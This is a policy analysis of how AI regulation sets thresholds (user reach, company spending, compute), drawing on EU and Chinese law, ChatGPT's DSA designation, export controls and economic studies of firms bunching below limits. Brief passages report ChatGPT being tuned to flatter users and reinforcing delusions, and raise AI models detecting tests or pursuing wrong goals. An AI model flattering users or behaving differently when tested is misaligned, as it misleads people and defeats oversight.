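The argument for counting users concerns harms that are too small to notice one at a time. A chatbot may lean slightly towards one side of a political question, or make every nurse in its stories a woman. One such answer changes very little, but the same slant in answers to millions of people could gradually change what a society believes. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this argument. It applies whatever people use the model for, and to mediocre models as well as leading ones, since a model doesn't need to be especially capable to be biased.

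Röttger and colleagues expect these harms to be less severe than those from dangerous abilities, because wide use alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider it almost certain that the harms are already happening. They don't measure them, so their case depends on multiplying the harm to each user by the number of users. For effects on public opinion, this works only if the errors point the same way. If a model misled half its users in one direction and half in the other, public opinion might hardly move, but a user who acted on wrong medical advice would still be hurt.

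An invented example shows how far user numbers can mislead. The expected harm in a year is

users × chance of a failure per user × cost of a failure

| | Popular assistant | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 |
| Chance of a failure per user per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of each failure | $1,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected failures per year | 10,000 | 0.0005 |
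| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $50 million |

The assistant has two million times as many users, but the specialist model's expected harm is five times as large. If just one in 1,000 of the assistant's users suffered a failure, the order would reverse, and the assistant's expected harm would be $100 million, twice that of the specialist model.

The estimate for the assistant is also easier to check. The assistant would produce about 27 failures a day, so complaints would soon show whether the figure was roughly right. The specialist model would run for 2,000 years on average before its first failure, so no record of past incidents could confirm the estimate. Any plausible user threshold would cover the assistant but not the specialist model, so a regulator worried about both also needs a capability trigger.

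The number of users still matters for severe misuse when a model is open to everyone. If one person in ten million would try to build a weapon, an assistant with 100 million users would have about ten such users, while a specialist model with far fewer users would almost certainly have none. The harm those ten could do would depend on the model's abilities.

### Reach in European and Chinese law

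Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the factors the Commission considers when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, including two counts of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. It also considers the number of registered end-users, with no set threshold. Neither count automatically subjects a model to the stricter rules for models posing systemic risk, because the Commission weighs both counts along with the other factors.

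The threshold of 10,000 is low because a business customer may build a product that serves a million people. But that customer counts the same as a bakery that uses the model to answer emails. The count also applies to each model separately, so if a developer had 24,000 business customers spread evenly over three models, each model would have 8,000 and none would meet the presumption. This could happen without any intent to avoid the rules, since developers release new versions every few months and customers switch gradually.

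A model that the Commission designated for its reach would also come under duties written mostly to address dangerous abilities. Röttger and colleagues compared the harms of wide use with a draft of the EU's code of practice and found that risks to democracy and non-discrimination were secondary in the draft. The duty to protect a model against theft, for example, does not reduce its political slant. The general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover bias, but only if the provider chose to look for it.

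China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, use reach as a trigger but set no numerical threshold. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if their services have the capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Older Chinese internet rules apply the same phrase to forums, chat groups, live streaming and other services through which the public can express opinions or organise. Officials can therefore apply these duties to a new service with few users, and a provider can't avoid them by keeping its user count low. However, providers have no figure to check themselves against. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so these duties don't cover models used only internally.

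### ChatGPT and the threshold of 45 million

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets a much higher threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Online platforms and search engines face the law's strictest duties once the European Commission designates them as having at least that many. Services publish their own user figures every six months, and OpenAI reports one for ChatGPT's search feature.

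| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Search Engine Land reported the first two figures, and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT search passed the threshold in the autumn of 2025, with almost three times the required number of users. The Commission designated it on August 31, 2026, more than ten months after OpenAI published that figure.

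The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines, and the delay arose because ChatGPT did not fit neatly into either category, not because of its user numbers. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical in October 2025. In April 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the question. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argued that ChatGPT was a hybrid of the two, since it searches the web but also offers custom applications and lasting conversations.

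The Commission also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), but classified it as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web. The choice affected liability because platforms have some legal protection for content their users upload, as Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content.

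It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a broader reading is possible. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the search service, and they think the chat function may be one of those systems.

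The DSA's trigger is therefore only partly independent of how a service is used. The regulator can apply it without knowing what people ask ChatGPT, but must decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. The user count reflected ChatGPT's growth within months, while classifying it legally took much longer, and the legal category may not cover the conversations in which a slanted answer would matter most.

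The resulting duties suit harms that come from wide use. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data to study such risks. These researchers could then test for the kind of bias that Röttger and colleagues describe but do not measure.

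### Who counts the users

The Commission designated ChatGPT based on user numbers that OpenAI had declared. OpenAI counts only people who use search, and it warns against relying on the figure for anything except DSA compliance. This choice no longer matters much for ChatGPT, since search alone has four times the required 45 million users. It may well have mattered in March 2025, when OpenAI reported 41.3 million search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe search users as only part of ChatGPT's user base, so a count of everyone who chatted could have exceeded the threshold.

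A company can gain from how it chooses to count users without falsifying anything. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, had reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. It sells both its own goods and those of other merchants, and it argued in court that only people who had seen the other merchants' offers should count. It estimated from its sales that there were about 31 million of them. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025, holding that the Commission could count all the users because Zalando could not show which ones had seen only its own goods.

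That ruling removes one incentive for gaming, because a company can't benefit from the uncertainty it creates by not separating its users. The ruling doesn't help when the total is in doubt. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users in early 2024, just below the threshold, and outsiders had no independent count to check this against.

Röttger and colleagues propose that whoever makes an AI model available should report its number of users every month. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This excludes people who only read an article the model wrote, because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

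The host of a chat service would count registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. For unregistered users, it would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several. A company that sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers connect their own software to the model, would count those customers. The authority would then add up the counts reported for each model.

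The number of API customers alone is a poor measure of how many people use a model. Suppose 3,000 customers connect to a model, and one of them runs an app with two million users. The model's developer sees only 3,000 users, but the app's owner would also report its users, so the authority would count about 2,003,000. It would count some people twice, which Röttger and colleagues consider negligible.

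They rule out publicly available measures, such as downloads, social media mentions and search traffic, because none of these shows how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would not work either, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. They also prefer user counts to revenue or staff numbers for deciding who must report, since a small company can have many users. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and the trigger threshold to be in the millions.

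This system would still depend on figures from the companies, and they could game the minimum number of requests. A chat service could send each question to one of ten nearly identical models. If the minimum were five requests a month, a person who asked 40 questions would reach each model about four times and might not count as a user of any of them. Counting users across all of a company's models would prevent this, but the count would then describe the company instead of the model.

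### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the trigger should be based on the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

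Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with drug makers and banks. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. They supervise many banks as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since their models change constantly and much of the risk depends on how developers guard secrets, vet staff and monitor their own systems.

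An entity-based trigger, such as one based on spending, also prevents a developer from avoiding oversight by dividing its work among several models. A product may run hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which would cross a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another case, in which a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

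A spending threshold can also lead to accounting disputes. A company might classify research as product development, or move it to a separate firm with the same investors. Rules that count affiliates, as California's SB 53 does for revenue, make the second tactic harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. Generalist legislators can also follow changes in companies and budgets more easily than changes in models.

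A spending threshold would exempt small firms even if their models were dangerous. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so a firm with a yearly budget of $50 million could pay for several such runs and still spend only a twentieth of the proposed threshold. Adapting somebody else's open-weight model to biology would cost even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard the exemption of small firms as an advantage, because regulators have few experts and should use them where the risk is greatest. That argument is reasonable for abilities that appear first at the largest companies, but the threshold gives no protection once smaller firms can reproduce those abilities cheaply.

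A proposed ballot measure in California combined several measures of size. Under Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a company would have had to meet at least two of six tests:

- a valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
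- training with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 AI employees worldwide

It would also have had to do substantial AI research in California and have a system above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set and review every year.

Having six tests makes the proposal harder to game, because a company that kept its revenue low could still qualify through its valuation and the capital it had raised. But a firm of 40 people with $200 million in funding could meet at most one test unless investors valued it very highly. The proposal would also have missed a large developer that had fewer than 100 AI staff in California and did its main research elsewhere, no matter how many Californians used its products.

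For companies already covered by the proposal, adding more than five million new California users within six months would initially have been enough alone to count as an expansion that they had to report to the commission. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that running the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies. The measure's proponent withdrew it before it reached a vote, on February 26, 2026, three weeks after the state had cleared it for signature gathering, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

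### What a revenue threshold spares

A revenue threshold mainly protects companies from costs. Legislators raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) does not tie the new figure to any estimate of risk.

The change matters most to mid-sized companies, such as one with $300 million in yearly revenue and a model above the compute threshold. Such a company would have needed a safety framework under the lower revenue threshold, but under the higher one it has only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. The legislature therefore spared mid-sized companies the continuing work of a safety programme but kept them under some oversight.

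Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford that work, but a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sells nothing has no revenue, though it may be able to train a model as capable as its competitors'. It would have the lighter duties under SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, and the ballot proposal's tests could have covered it through its funding and valuation.

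### Models that never leave the company

A model that only its developer uses has no customers and no registered business users. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was an example, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a model through a private interface, but no AI developer has millions of employees, so an internal model would fall far below the threshold they have in mind.

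The number of users is also a poor measure of risk inside an AI company, because one employee can start hundreds of agents. If 3,000 employees each ran 200 agents, the model would have 3,000 users but 600,000 running copies. The number of agents and their access to sensitive systems would be a better measure, but only the developer has that information.

SB 53's coverage of internal models depends on compute and revenue. Its transparency reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers below the revenue threshold don't have to send these summaries, so one could use a frontier model internally for a year without having to report to the state unless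 a critical safety incident occurred.

An entity-based trigger works better for models used only inside a company, provided the company is large. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the other software and staff involved, which a regulator who supervised the whole company could also examine. But the regulator would still have to learn about the model from the company, since no customer could complain about it.

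### Models that anyone can download

User thresholds are hard to apply to open-weight models, which may have millions of users whom nobody counts. A single download may supply a service with a million customers, or it may be an automated test that nobody looks at. Download counts also don't show when people stop using a model, so a regulator could not tell when the model's reach had fallen below a threshold.

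Röttger and colleagues' proposal partly solves this by making the companies that run such models for others report how many users they have. If ten hosting companies each served 400,000 people with the same open-weight model, the authority would add up their reports and find four million users, even if the model's developer knew of none. The count would leave out people who run a model only on their own computers. Röttger and colleagues consider this group too small to matter for a threshold in the millions. Leaving them out is reasonable when the concern is bias but not when it is misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards has good reason to run it privately.

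The ballot proposal instead treated the decision to release a model under a fully open licence as an expansion that needed an assessment beforehand, though it exempted such models from most of its rules. The assessment therefore happens at the last point where the developer still has control. A user count is available only after release, when neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

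## Thresholds in other fields: evidence on gaming and updating

The oldest compute thresholds for AI models date from 2023, so nobody yet has a long record of how developers behave near them or how well officials keep them current. Regulators in other fields have used numerical thresholds for decades. The closest precedent is a performance limit on computer exports, which the US government raised repeatedly as ordinary computers reached it. Economists have also measured how many French companies and American banks stay just below a threshold, and how much doing so costs them.

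### The export limit for supercomputers

The United States requires a licence to export very powerful computers to some countries, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. For years officials measured the computers' performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is a measure of speed, whereas the thresholds for AI models are based on a total number of operations.

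*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the history of the limit. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so without revisions the rule would have covered practically every office PC. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The later figures below are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers had a lower limit until 2000.

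| Change announced | Computers needing a licence | Time since previous change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Above 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | Above 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | Above 7,000 | About 2 years |
| July 1999 | Above 12,300 | 3.5 years |
| February 2000 | Above 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | Above 28,000 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | Above 85,000 | 5 months |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 | 1 year |
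| February 2006 | New limit and new formula | 4 years |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average, but the increases were uneven. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose to 27 times that level in the next two and a half.

Congress slowed some of these changes. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling these countries a computer above a second, lower limit. The sale then needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. The president could raise this notification limit, but only six months after justifying the change to Congress. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, while the notification limit stayed at 12,500 until the following February. During those months, the seller of a 20,000-MTOPS machine still had to notify the government, even though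 the machine was below the new licence limit.

### What the auditors found

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed every change to the limit from 1996 to 2006 and found the justification inadequate each time. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could still control such computers. The 1997 law then required the president, before raising the limit, to report whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found gaps in the reports on the next four increases, which came in July 1999 (*Export Controls*, 1999), twice in 2000 (*Export Controls*, 2000), and in January 2001 (*Export Controls*, 2001).

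The most detailed review, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), examines the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The White House had told Congress that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a server in May. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and Commerce Department officials said they lacked the resources to formally study what foreign companies sold. Demand was also low. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

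GAO also found that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it believed it could control. A limit meant to keep militarily useful computers from certain countries had therefore come to follow what companies were selling. An AI threshold that tracks the leading developers could likewise come to follow the market rather than its purpose.

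The government could reasonably argue that the old limit no longer worked. In 2000 GAO itself had called the control system ineffective, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. But they were hard to operate, since staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically. The Defense Department concluded in a 2001 analysis that clusters did not match a single powerful computer. Although the limit could not prevent military computing, it probably still made it slower and more expensive.

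Developers can't avoid a training-compute threshold by clustering machines, because the threshold applies to the total operations across all of them. A product that combines several smaller models is a closer parallel to clustering.

### Replacing the metric took ten years

The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By 2000, government experts and industry representatives had told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid because it mismeasured the performance of new processor designs and did not account for clusters. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping it in 2001. Yet the United States did not adopt a new formula, measured in "weighted teraflops", until February 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress on this change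 was also incomplete.

The law caused part of the delay. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that Congress would have to act before anyone could replace MTOPS, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. Officials also had no obviously better measure. A technical committee had examined three alternatives, and none would have dealt with clusters. Some supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, much as defenders of compute thresholds do today.

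The United States could raise its export-control threshold quickly, but it did so without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinates such controls. The US limit was 190,000 MTOPS, while theirs was 28,000. GAO noted that this difference gave American exporters an advantage, and State Department officials feared it would make agreement on other export controls harder.

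### Chips made to fit under the limit

More recent export rules for AI chips show how quickly a company can design a product around a published number. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

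Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had to lower only the data rate, which was easier to give up than processing power. The H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023.

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, to stay just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

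Nvidia still designed chips around the rules under the new metric, but it had to give up much more processing performance to do so. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing speed, while the H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's score. The H20 was still useful because it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The score leaves memory speed out. A limit on a single number can therefore restrict one ability quite well and miss another that the regulator also cares about.

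### How economists measure avoidance

If crossing a threshold is costly, some companies will stay just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. They measure it by comparing the number of companies near the threshold with the number they would expect from the rest of the distribution. For example, if they expect 100 companies to have 49 employees and find 160, the excess is 60.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied France, where many duties begin at 50 employees. A company of that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Large-scale dismissals also become more expensive. The main data came from tax records for 1995 to 2007 and covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

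Company sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The French data showed a cluster just below 50, a dip just above it, and a lower line for all larger firms. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would explain the cluster and the dip. Only a cost that grows with every worker would also lower the line for firms far above 50. The size of that drop therefore gives an estimate of the cost:

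τ = T^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1))

Here τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of labour, and T is the number of larger firms as a share of the number the unbroken line predicts. θ measures how much output grows when a firm adds workers, and Garicano and colleagues set it at 0.8 in their main calculation. For illustration, if β is 1.8 and France has 9 percent fewer larger firms than expected, then T is 0.91 and τ is about 1.024, so the duties raise labour costs by about 2.4 percent.

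Garicano and colleagues put the actual figure at 2.3 percent. They estimated that the duties cost France 3.4 percent of its GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These GDP estimates depend on a model of the whole economy, so they are less certain than the bunching.

### Companies with 49 employees on paper

Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. The tax records used the number of employees each company declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated that number from payroll records, which list every worker and carry heavy fines for errors. They used the same definition of company size, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

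The pattern of errors suggests that many were deliberate. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent just below the threshold to about 70 percent above it. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and those with 51 to leave out two. Both omissions give a declared count of 49, which careless bookkeeping would not produce so consistently.

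The legal duties depended on a different count, which was complicated to calculate and not public. The figure on the tax form did not affect a company's taxes, so inspectors had little reason to check it. But it was often the only figure that unions and employees could find. In practice, whether a company took on the duties often depended on this declared number. The share of companies with a works council, or about to elect one, jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent once the number passed 49.

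This weakens the estimate of economic cost, because a company that only misreports its size has not given up any growth and may not have borne the costs that larger firms bear in the model. Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and found a similar cost, because their estimate depends mostly on the lower line for larger firms. The two groups still disagree about how much the duties cost, but both find that the threshold affected what companies declared.

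The French experience suggests that regulators should check AI developers' compute figures against records that developers have a strong reason to keep accurate, such as cloud provider bills.

### Banks just below $10 billion

Banks find it harder to misstate their size, because they report their balance sheets to supervisors every quarter. Under the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on its debit card fees and report to a new consumer protection agency. Above $50 billion, it also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity rules and plan for its own failure.

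*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) examined about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with more than $1 billion in assets, from 2001 to 2019. After the Act, banks clustered below both thresholds. They had not done so before 2010, and they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also reported clustering below $10 billion.

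A bank that stays small gives up some profit. In the model that Alvero and colleagues use, the share it loses is

1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of the size the bank would otherwise choose, divided by the threshold. For a threshold of $10 billion, the formula gives these losses:

| Size the bank would otherwise choose | Profit lost by staying at $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $11 billion | 0.4% |
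| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.3% |
| $20 billion | 15.3% |

A bank that stays below a threshold to avoid regulation loses very little if it would otherwise have been just above it, but the loss grows quickly the larger the bank would have been. Alvero and colleagues found that the largest banks to hold back would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets, and concluded that the duties that begin at $10 billion cost a bank about 0.41 percent of its yearly profits. The duties that begin at $50 billion cost another 0.11 percent. Together, they would cost a $50 billion bank about $4.16 million a year, equal to the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

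These estimates are much lower than the industry's own. One survey put the cost of the Act at 9.9 percent of profits and another at 1.8 percent. The bunching method relies on an assumption about how bank sizes would look without the rules, although a different assumption produced similar results. It also measures only the cost to banks, not the benefit of a safer financial system. Still, the results suggest that legislators should be cautious when companies say what a threshold will cost them.

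In 2018 Congress relaxed many of the rules and raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The estimated cost of crossing the $10 billion threshold then fell by about half, and the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold almost disappeared. Only one year of data was available after the change, but the result supports the view that banks had been avoiding the duties.

The cap on debit card fees still begins at $10 billion, a figure Congress never linked to inflation. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which criticises the cap, counts roughly 130 institutions above the threshold. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, $10 billion after 16 years buys what $6.7 billion bought at the start. The cap therefore gradually covers banks that are smaller in real terms, without anyone deciding that it should. Revenue thresholds in AI laws will likewise cover smaller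 companies over time unless legislators adjust them.

### Gaming a test or an internal model

A company can also pass a test without meeting the standard behind it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official laboratory test and to limit their emissions fully only during the test. The EU later added emissions measurements on the road. The equivalent remedy for AI models that detect tests would be to monitor them in real use.

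Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. The more risk a bank's loans and investments carry, the more capital it must hold, and large banks may estimate that risk with their own models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how banks chose favourable assumptions to lower their estimates. International regulators responded with a floor, so the figure a bank uses for its risk-weighted assets must now be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

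A floor of this kind could also work for AI capability tests. A developer could use its own methods, but a standard set of tests would limit how far its assessment could fall below the regulator's. The floor would not help with abilities that the standard tests miss.

### Financial supervision as a model for AI

Financial regulators often use numerical thresholds only to decide which companies to examine. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, can place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. Under guidance from 2012, the council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then examined each company and voted on whether to place it under supervision. It could also consider a company that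 didn't meet the thresholds.

This combination makes gaming harder, because a company that stays below a numerical threshold can't be sure of avoiding supervision. But designation depends on officials who are willing to use the power and can defend their decisions in court. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. MetLife persuaded a federal court to overturn its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had withdrawn the other three. Mehta adds that the council tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below its compute threshold could face the same difficulties.

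Mehta proposes a similar system for models that AI companies use internally. Officials could designate a whole company as systemically important, and each model would also have a score for how far the damage could spread if it pursued the wrong goals:

score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. A model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10^25. Models with higher scores would face more testing, more audits and slower deployment.

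The safeguards would also depend on how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and how many hours experts have spent testing it. Hours would count for more if the testers were independent or had fuller access. A developer that tested its model too little would face stricter controls, so it could not benefit from avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

Officials would also follow an index of how fast AI abilities are growing across the industry. When it rose, they would have to explain publicly whether they were tightening the rules, but they would still make the decision. Bank regulators use credit growth in much the same way when they decide how much extra capital banks need.

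The proposal has weaknesses that the banking rules do not. Because A and R are relative, one company's release changes the score for everyone else, as happens with relative compute thresholds. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy rating of the model in the example would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score would halve. A regulator would also need to know how the company deploys the model, so the score is not fully independent of use.

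Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison. Auditors have no rule for checking a model's abilities like the one that a bank's assets must balance its liabilities and capital. Nobody can do anything comparable to a central bank's crisis lending once a dangerous AI system has spread. Nobody has calibrated the measures yet, so they could make the system look more precise than it is. Mehta therefore wants to start with voluntary trials.

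### What carries over to AI thresholds

The bank study is the best guide to which developers would avoid a compute threshold. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stay below the EU's threshold by cutting 9 percent of its compute, probably with little effect on the model, while one that planned to use 10^26 would have to cut 90 percent. Regulators should therefore expect avoidance mainly from developers whose plans are just above the threshold, unless efficient training methods allow large cuts with little loss of performance. Developers also have less reason to avoid a threshold that brings only light duties.

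Regulators could not easily detect this bunching. The French study covered about 200,000 firms, while only a few dozen AI models are near any threshold, and outside estimates of their compute are too rough to show a cluster just below 10^25. Verified figures from developers would help, but with so few models, regulators would learn more by asking a developer why it stopped a particular training run where it did.

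The history of export controls suggests that officials should be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its number. Otherwise, they may spend years adjusting a measure that no longer works. They also need staff who can check the industry's claims, since companies have more to gain from a higher threshold than from an accurate one. Every change to the supercomputer limit between 1992 and 2002 was an increase, so this history has no example of officials lowering a threshold, which they may need to do for an AI threshold to track danger.

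## Case reports: what happened when an unexpected use appeared

Banks and chip makers adjusted to thresholds they knew about in advance. AI oversight faces a harder problem when people start using a model in a way that neither its developer nor any regulator planned for. In two of the four cases below, the first warning came from users, journalists and victims' families. In the third it came from a company's own monitoring, and in the fourth from an experiment by the developers. No compute or capability threshold gave the first warning in any of the four.

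### Emotional reliance on chatbots

People have confided in chatbots since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw users grow attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. The app Replika has been marketed as a companion since 2017. More recently, people began to rely on general assistants in the same way. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using it for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected.

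The early evidence came largely from OpenAI. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the company and the MIT Media Lab automatically searched more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated among a small group of heavy users. Trial participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

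In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people who depend on ChatGPT's answers being safe. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse.

Families' lawsuits brought the harm from chatbots to public attention. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI. The following month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The FTC used a general power to demand information from businesses, which does not depend on a model's size or purpose.

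State attorneys general also used general law. On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

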